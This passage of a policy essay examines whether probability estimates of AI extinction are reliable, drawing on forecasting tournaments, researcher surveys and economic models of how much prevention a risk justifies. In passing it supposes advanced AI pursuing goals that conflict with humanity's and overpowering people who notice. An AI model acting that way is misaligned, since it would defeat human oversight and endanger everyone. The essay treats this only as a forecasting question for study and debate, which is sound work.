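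Committee members at the launch wanted researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (*Arms Control Today*), Ross (2025) describes the scientists as divided. Officials still have no agreed figure for the probability that a given war would cause a famine.

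### What nuclear winter changed

The clearest effects were on research. The US government spent about $3.5 million on nuclear winter studies in fiscal year 1985 and planned to spend $5.5 million in 1986. *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, noted that an earlier study for the Defense Department had found the theory plausible but very uncertain. Officials took the theory seriously in private as well. Records collected by the National Security Archive (2022) include a Defense Nuclear Agency briefing from February 1984 that warned of "atmospheric trauma" and a 1988 government study that projected severe disruption of food supplies.

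However, Johns Hopkins APL (2023), a laboratory that works for the American military, judges that the prospect of nuclear winter has had "very little—if any—impact on US nuclear strategy". Weinberger's report is consistent with this, since every policy he examined stayed in place.

The best-known claim that nuclear winter research influenced policy comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who said in a 2000 interview that models by Russian and American scientists had been a great stimulus to him and others to act. He became Soviet leader in March 1985, the same month Weinberger told Congress that Soviet scientists had done little original work on the subject and that Moscow was using it for propaganda. Gorbachev could speak to his own motives, but he was recalling them after 15 years, and he had other reasons to want disarmament, including the cost of the arms race. In 1987 he and Reagan agreed to eliminate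 their land-based medium-range missiles, which Reagan had first proposed in 1981, two years before the TTAPS paper.

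## Are probabilities of AI catastrophe reliable enough to guide policy?

A probability of AI catastrophe is usually somebody's judgment, so critics have much less to check than they did with World3 and nuclear winter, where they could dispute equations, ore reserves and tonnes of smoke. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate that chance, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

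Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should disregard such probabilities. They made their case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a number produced without a method isn't one. They don't object to forecasting in general, or to companies using these forecasts privately.

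### Three ways to justify a probability

The most common way to justify a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment. Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters for 20 years, notes that a Greek exit from the euro had no precedent in 2015 but could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

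Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI has much less in common with any recorded event. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but none of these helps to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A reader of AI as Normal Technology suggested another class, encounters between peoples with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. That class would give a much higher probability of catastrophe than the industrial revolution does, and there is no agreed way to choose between them.

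A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Models such as Biological Anchors rely on assumptions about the human brain that are much shakier than the physics of asteroids.

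The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgment. People often trust a forecaster with a good record even if she can't fully explain her reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can have such a record for extinction, partly because a good record on elections or wars may not carry over, and partly because the usual scoring rules barely penalize people who exaggerate rare dangers.

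They illustrate the second problem with two imaginary forecasters, who answer different sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The logarithmic rule scores each forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. If ε is the second forecaster's floor, her average score is worse by only about

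ε² ÷ 4.

With a floor of 1%, the difference in score is 0.000025 per question, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.3. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million questions to distinguish this difference from luck, or around a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

Those totals apply if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the effect of luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. About 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, because about five of the events would happen, while the second forecaster's probabilities would imply ten. So exaggeration is easier to detect than the essay claims. But the test would still use other rare events, and someone would have to show that skill at forecasting those carries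 over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to give a higher estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they leave those reasons out because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. Sagan's omission of a correction from his case about nuclear winter biased it in the opposite direction.

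### What numbers are good for

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers use vague words instead. Narayanan and Kapoor write about policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", which could mean one in a million to one reader and 1% to another. But people also interpret numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a p(doom) of 15% and considered herself an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider about a thousandth of that optimistic.

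Numbers do make confusion easier to spot. In a reply to the essay, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus imagined someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. She sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a current estimate of at least one in 100,000, ten times the one she gave. The employee was making a different point and doesn't seem to have noticed the problem. It would have been impossible to detect if she had only said "very unlikely" and "more worried".

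Other people can also check forecasts against what happens. In mid-December 2021, the Metaculus community put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Its estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But nobody would be left to check a forecast of extinction that came true, and humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly help anyone decide whether 0.4% or 3% was the better estimate. In practice, people can only check forecasters on smaller and earlier questions.

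### The 2022 tournament and its results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants could earn money by persuading others to change their forecasts.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the best exercise of its kind and use it as evidence for their argument. They read the participants' written reasons and found much the same speculation about superintelligence that anyone might offer.

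By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probabilities they had given to outcomes that occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
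| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better here, but the four tests are not independent, because the same few generations of language models produced all the results. The participants made the opposite mistake on green technology, overestimating how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million tonnes among experts, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

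Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts but still did not beat the trend rule.

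The institute compared participants' accuracy with their views on long-term risks, including AI, and found correlations close to zero. So neither the experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks nor the superforecasters' general reputation proves whether 3% is right or too high. Skill may still matter, because thirty-eight questions measure it only roughly, and rough measurement tends to hide a real correlation.

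There are other reasons to doubt that accuracy on short-range questions carries over to forecasts of human extinction. Forecasters can do well on short-range questions by assuming that trends continue, but extinction would break those trends. They also learn from feedback, which comes within a few years for benchmark forecasts but never for forecasts of extinction. Finally, forecasting a test score requires knowing how fast AI models improve. Forecasting extinction also requires knowing whether advanced AI would pursue goals that conflict with ours, whether people would notice in time, and whether the AI could overpower them if they did.

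### What follows from underestimating AI

It is tempting to conclude that forecasters who underestimated AI's progress must have underestimated the danger too. To a first approximation, the probability of extinction from advanced AI by 2100 is

P(advanced AI by 2100) × P(extinction, given advanced AI).

Benchmark results mostly affect the estimated probability that advanced AI arrives, which cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving this century. If she becomes certain that it will arrive, her estimate rises to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' median. To go much higher, she would have to raise the probability that advanced AI, once it arrives, causes a catastrophe. Faster progress could justify this, since researchers and governments would have less time to prepare. But she would need a reason beyond test scores to think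 that the extra time makes a large difference.

The underestimates matter more for questions of timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its April and May 2026 survey asked about AGI but did not produce a probability of extinction. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

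The panel also forecast the 80% time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI system completes four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That is less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours, which the median expert had given the record only an even chance of reaching by 2030.

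Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of milestones like these are more useful for policy than forecasts of extinction. Forecasters have a poor record on AI milestones, but officials can see that they tend to predict them too late. If a measure takes years to prepare, officials have good reason to plan for dates well before the experts' median. They can do this by following RAND's advice to sort policies by how much they depend on timing.

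Even milestone forecasts are easy to misreport. Some of the panel's questions require experts to predict other panellists' answers. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would describe progress by 2030 as closest to a "rapid" scenario, which isn't the same as a 23% chance of that scenario. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first presented the figure as an ordinary probability and corrected this after criticism.

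### What the forecasters disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a smaller study of 22 people who disagreed sharply. The "concerned" group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The institute asked them to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Even one of the best questions would probably close the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. The groups were much closer on the chance of a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptical group at 30%. Much of their dispute is therefore about how soon AI could do such damage and what form it would take.

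*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the sources of disagreement among guests interviewed on the Lex Fridman podcast. It used language models to break the guests' arguments into premises, and two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers. Optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs compared, against 37% for jobs. The guests seldom disagreed about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks control is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but the result fits what the institute found with its 22 participants.

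Economists show a similar pattern. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts to forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The experts' long-run forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. If the same is true of extinction, better forecasts of AI capabilities will not resolve most of the disagreement about p(doom).

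### What the surveys measure

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It conducted the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. Of the 2,052 people who replied, 1,580 qualified for the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in such venues.

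The researchers gave a median probability of 10% that AI will cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, up from 5% in 2023. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. Across the survey's three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%.

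| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Sceptical" group of the 22-person study | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
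| "Concerned" group of the 22-person study | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |

Some of the variation in the table arises because the questions cover different events and periods. But wording affects the answers even when it should make little difference. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain.

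Answers to the extinction question also depend on how it is asked. In 2023 AI Impacts assigned three versions of it to respondents at random. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the third, even though the third asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, which is just one of the ways AI could cause either outcome. The tournament's organisers found a far larger effect when they gave a group of respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's probabilities of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, which is like going from 5% to about 1 in 20 million.

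AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this doesn't undermine its results, because a researcher who believed the risk was tiny would round it to 0% or 1%, and because nobody has yet replicated the finding. It also responds to the objection that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The 2023 invitation did not mention risk, about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that the survey captured what AI researchers would answer, but not that their answers are accurate.

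Another objection, reported in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is that the AI Impacts survey promotes the idea of extinction merely by asking about it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of AI researchers in a different survey named existential risk as their greatest worry. The two surveys' results are compatible, since a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misuse, which is already happening.

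A much broader definition of catastrophe can produce higher probabilities. In a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The study's definition included losses of more than $100 billion, which a bad hurricane can cause. An official who quotes that study alongside a forecast of extinction is comparing very different events.

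AI Impacts itself calls the researchers' survey answers rough estimates, and thinks they justify urgent investigation more than action on the exact figures. The answers do refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to ignore such surveys, arguing that averaging many guesses doesn't help if the people guessing share the same biases.

### Does an unreliable number justify inaction?

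The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 disagreed about the pace of AI development. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that suit a wide range of estimates of catastrophic risk and are worth having even if that risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk.

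Narayanan and Kapoor develop this position in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades as companies and institutions adapt. They think people can keep control through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They want governments to fund research on risks, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and make society better at absorbing harm. They oppose efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

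A reader of the 2024 essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. No one has a reference class for a worldwide restriction on AI development, or a tested theory of its effects. The 2025 essay gives reasons to oppose restrictions, but it relies on the history of earlier technologies, and the 2024 essay had dismissed the industrial revolution as a basis for estimating existential risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they always accepted qualitative lessons from the past, but people who fear AI can draw such lessons too, and some of those favour restrictions.

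Requiring a policy to be worthwhile even if the risk of catastrophe is negligible isn't neutral about that risk, because an official who believed the probability was zero would apply the same test. A reader might ask why governments shouldn't also check that their policies would be adequate if the risk is high.

An official can use unreliable estimates without trusting any one of them. Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and that a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. The measure's benefit is then 0.38 units at the superforecasters' median, 3 at the AI experts' median and 12 at the experts' upper quartile. It is worth taking at all three estimates if it costs 0.2 units, and at none of them if it costs 20. The choice of estimate affects the decision only if the cost is between 0.38 and 12 units. At a cost of 2 units, for example, the measure is worth taking at either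 of the experts' estimates but not at the superforecasters' median. These comparisons assume that the measure really would remove a tenth of the risk.

For these middling measures, Narayanan and Kapoor can still appeal to their principle that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. The principle concerns who should have to prove their case, and someone who privately puts the risk at 20% could accept it. But it applies only to measures that restrict people. A tax-funded safety research programme takes people's money but doesn't restrict what they build, so the principle gives much less reason to reject it.

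## If a probability is accepted, how much intervention does it justify?

Economists and philosophers have calculated how much prevention a given probability of catastrophe justifies, with very different results. Some calculations would justify hundreds of billions of dollars of public spending. Another would justify launching superintelligent AI at once, even if it has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The results differ more because of assumptions about whose lives count and how beneficial AI would be if it went well than because of the size of the risk.

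### What a government would normally pay

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to escape a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

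Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, apply this price to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. Its value to Americans is

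R × D × N × V ÷ (1 + d)¹⁰,

where R is the risk reduction, D the share of humanity that the catastrophe would kill, N the population of the United States, V the value of a statistical life and d the yearly rate at which the government discounts later benefits.

Suppose the package lowers the chance of such a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. The catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at the start of the decade and the benefits arrive only at the end, so they discount the benefits by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even to someone who doesn't care about future generations.

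These figures are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk reduction. If the government also values each life at $11.8 million and uses a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The result depends mostly on R, the amount by which the package reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a total of 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They assume the package would remove about a twentieth of that risk. In support, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They concede that a full defence would take more space. With the cautious prices, the package breaks even if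 it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points, so someone who expects half the assumed effect should reject it, but that person should accept it with the higher price for each life and the 3% discount rate.

Only about $10 billion of the money would go to AI safety and governance. On the cautious figures, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but it is hard to check whether the research would achieve it. The case for the pandemic measures is much stronger. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the case for preparing doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

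Shulman and Thornley offer their calculation as an alternative to longtermism, the view that ensuring a good long-term future matters a great deal. Many longtermists argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent vast numbers of future lives. Shulman and Thornley reply that this argument "overshoots" because it would justify heavy taxes for tiny reductions in risk, and even self-sustaining colonies whose residents never meet the rest of humanity. They expect voters to reject such a policy and think that one based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

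### A share of national income

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses a similar price for AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, values a life at $10 million, so that escaping a 1% chance of death is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person.

That is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, the country could justify spending about 5% of GDP on it every year. In an early version of the paper, Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Americans have therefore accepted a similar cost before, whether or not they were right to.

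The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk. Spending that removed only a tenth of the risk would be worth $10,000 per person, or about 0.5% of GDP a year. Jones accepts that the answer depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. The $100,000 figure is also uncertain, because wage studies observe risks nearer to 1 in 10,000, and people with limited money may not pay 100 times as much to escape a risk 100 times as large.

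Jones supports the rough sum with a full economic model. In most of the scenarios he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, again without counting future generations. An investor's newsletter, Klement's *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, reports that if spending can remove a fifth of the risk instead of half, the best level is 5.9% of GDP, and if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren, it is 29.5%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

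### Growth against extinction

Safety research mainly costs money, whereas slowing or stopping AI means giving up whatever AI would have provided. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) studies this choice by imagining a planner who decides how long to let society use an AI that makes everyone richer but could also kill everyone.

In the simplest version, consumption grows by a proportion g each year and the yearly risk of extinction is δ. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in that year. One more year of AI brings a gain proportional to g and an expected loss proportional to δ × v, so the planner should stop when

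v = g ÷ δ.

As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from each extra dollar, so v rises until it reaches the stopping point. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

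Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that v starts at 6. The planner stops when v reaches 10.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2.4% |

All three planners accept the same forecast, but one takes a one-in-three chance of ending humanity, while the other two give up AI within five years. The forecast also affects their decisions. If the yearly risk were 2%, g ÷ δ would be 5, which is below the starting value of v, so none of them would use AI at all. They would also refuse it if the risk were still 1% but AI raised growth to only 5%.

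In this model, the planner can end the danger by switching AI off everywhere, and waiting does not make AI safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) allows safety to improve during a pause. In August 2025 he reported a coding error in his table of optimal pauses and published new code, under which pausing is optimal in some of the cases. Policymakers are unlikely to see such code, but an error in it can change the recommendation from "pause" to "don't pause" as easily as a change in the forecast can.

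The planners with a γ of 2 or 3 are cautious because they gain little from more consumption. But if AI also cures diseases, they are trading a risk to people's lives against extra years of life, and Jones finds that they should accept a far higher total risk.

### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to spread concern about extinction, takes this trade further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually.

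On average, people have about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would hold everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, launching it now lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any x below about 97% is acceptable. The 1,400 years do most of the work here. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%. Discounting also makes a large difference. For someone who discounts future years at 3% a year, the limit is about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years.

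Society could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let the risk start at p and fall at a continuous rate s, and let the yearly risk of death be m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Bostrom shows that the wait that gives people the longest lives on average is

ln[p × (m₀ + s) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)] ÷ s years.

Under the formula, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best delay is 9.4 years. But if safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, launching immediately is best in both cases, because too many people would die of other causes during a delay. A higher forecast therefore justifies a longer delay only if the delay reduces the risk fast enough.

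In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety work speeds up once researchers have an AGI to test. These models often favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance by moving development to less careful places. He also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

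### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The answer depends largely on whether only existing people are counted. Bostrom notes that when he counted future generations in a 2003 paper, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* proposed a compromise: people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. At the other extreme, a planner might care only about whether humanity survives. By Bostrom's account, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) concludes that such a planner should keep waiting while another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by a greater proportion than the chance that something else destroys humanity that year.

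The table applies all these views to the same case, an AI risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The last row assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

| What the planner cares about | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of existing people | 8 months | 19% |
| The same, with later years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 15% |
| Existing people who give up a tenth of their life expectancy | 11 years | 6% |
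| Humanity's survival only | 29 years | 1% |

Critics and defenders of the paper disagree about which row comes closest to what people want. One critic pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste to stay sealed for centuries, and that almost any politician would be horrified by the end of humanity, even if everyone alive could live out a happy life. Defenders answered that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. In his reply, Bostrom accepts that people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. He presents the paper as one part of a fuller moral view.

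Another objection is that anti-aging medicine might arrive without superintelligence, in which case fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that such progress would justify waiting longer. His formula also treats death as the worst possible outcome, but another reader worried about a future in which a few people control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant living 1,400 years that were as bad as the 1,400 years after success would be good, the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to just under 49%.

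In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks AI may kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's model implies that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch than younger people. But the model doesn't estimate how much risk AI poses or how quickly waiting would reduce it, and at a high enough risk it implies that Häggström should prefer delay too.

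### When a high risk lowers the stakes

People who count future generations usually assume that a high forecast strengthens the case for action. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that it can weaken the case, because in a very dangerous world humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this century.

Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and that each century it survives is worth v. (This v is unrelated to the one in Jones's model.) It survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

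v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

At a risk of 2% per century this comes to 49v, and at 20% it is only 4v.

Now suppose that an intervention cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings this century's v plus the value of everything after it, and together these are worth

v + v(1 − r) ÷ r = v ÷ r.

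The benefit of the intervention is therefore

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

The level of risk cancels out, so an intervention that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1v in both worlds, where v is the value of a single century. It adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 50v in the safer world, and 2 points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v in the more dangerous one. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only v.

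If an intervention cuts risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.05v when the risk is 2% and 0.005v when it is 20%, so someone who moves from the lower forecast to the higher one has a tenth as much reason to pay for it. She might still think that risk is easier to lower in a more dangerous world.

Prevention worth a tenth of a century's value is still worth a great deal, and Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk may be valuable without being astronomically so. His result also barely affects Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which counts the deaths of people alive now. Those people would lose about the same number of years whether or not later centuries are safe, so removing a tenth of a 20% risk is still worth about ten times as much as removing a tenth of a 2% risk.

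The usual reply to Thorstad is that r won't stay constant. On this view, humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which it has dangerous technology but has not yet learned to control it, and the risk will later fall to a low level. If the risk is r this century and q in every later one, surviving this century is worth v ÷ q, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f × r × v ÷ q.

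Now a high forecast for this century does make action more valuable. If r is 20% and f is a tenth, the benefit is 2v when the later risk is 1% per century, and 200v when it is 0.01%.

The reply has to assume that the risk will fall soon and to a very low level. If the 20% risk lasts for ten centuries before dropping to 0.01%, the benefit shrinks from 200v to about 27v, because humanity probably won't reach the safe period. If it lasts for twenty, the benefit is about 3v. Every serious danger also has to shrink. *Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall 2024) points out that removing one risk doesn't help much if the others remain. Settling space might help, since distant settlements could survive a plague or a war on earth, but it would help less against a hostile AI that could follow people into space.

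Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that the case for such a drop in risk is too weak unless it appeals to AI. Well-behaved superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, as Bostrom hopes. But anyone who relies on this to make the case for preventing extinction has a reason to want superintelligence sooner as well as a reason to make it safe. Bostrom cites a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued that faster growth could shorten the dangerous period and improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it raised the risk in the meantime.

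### Tiny chances of enormous losses

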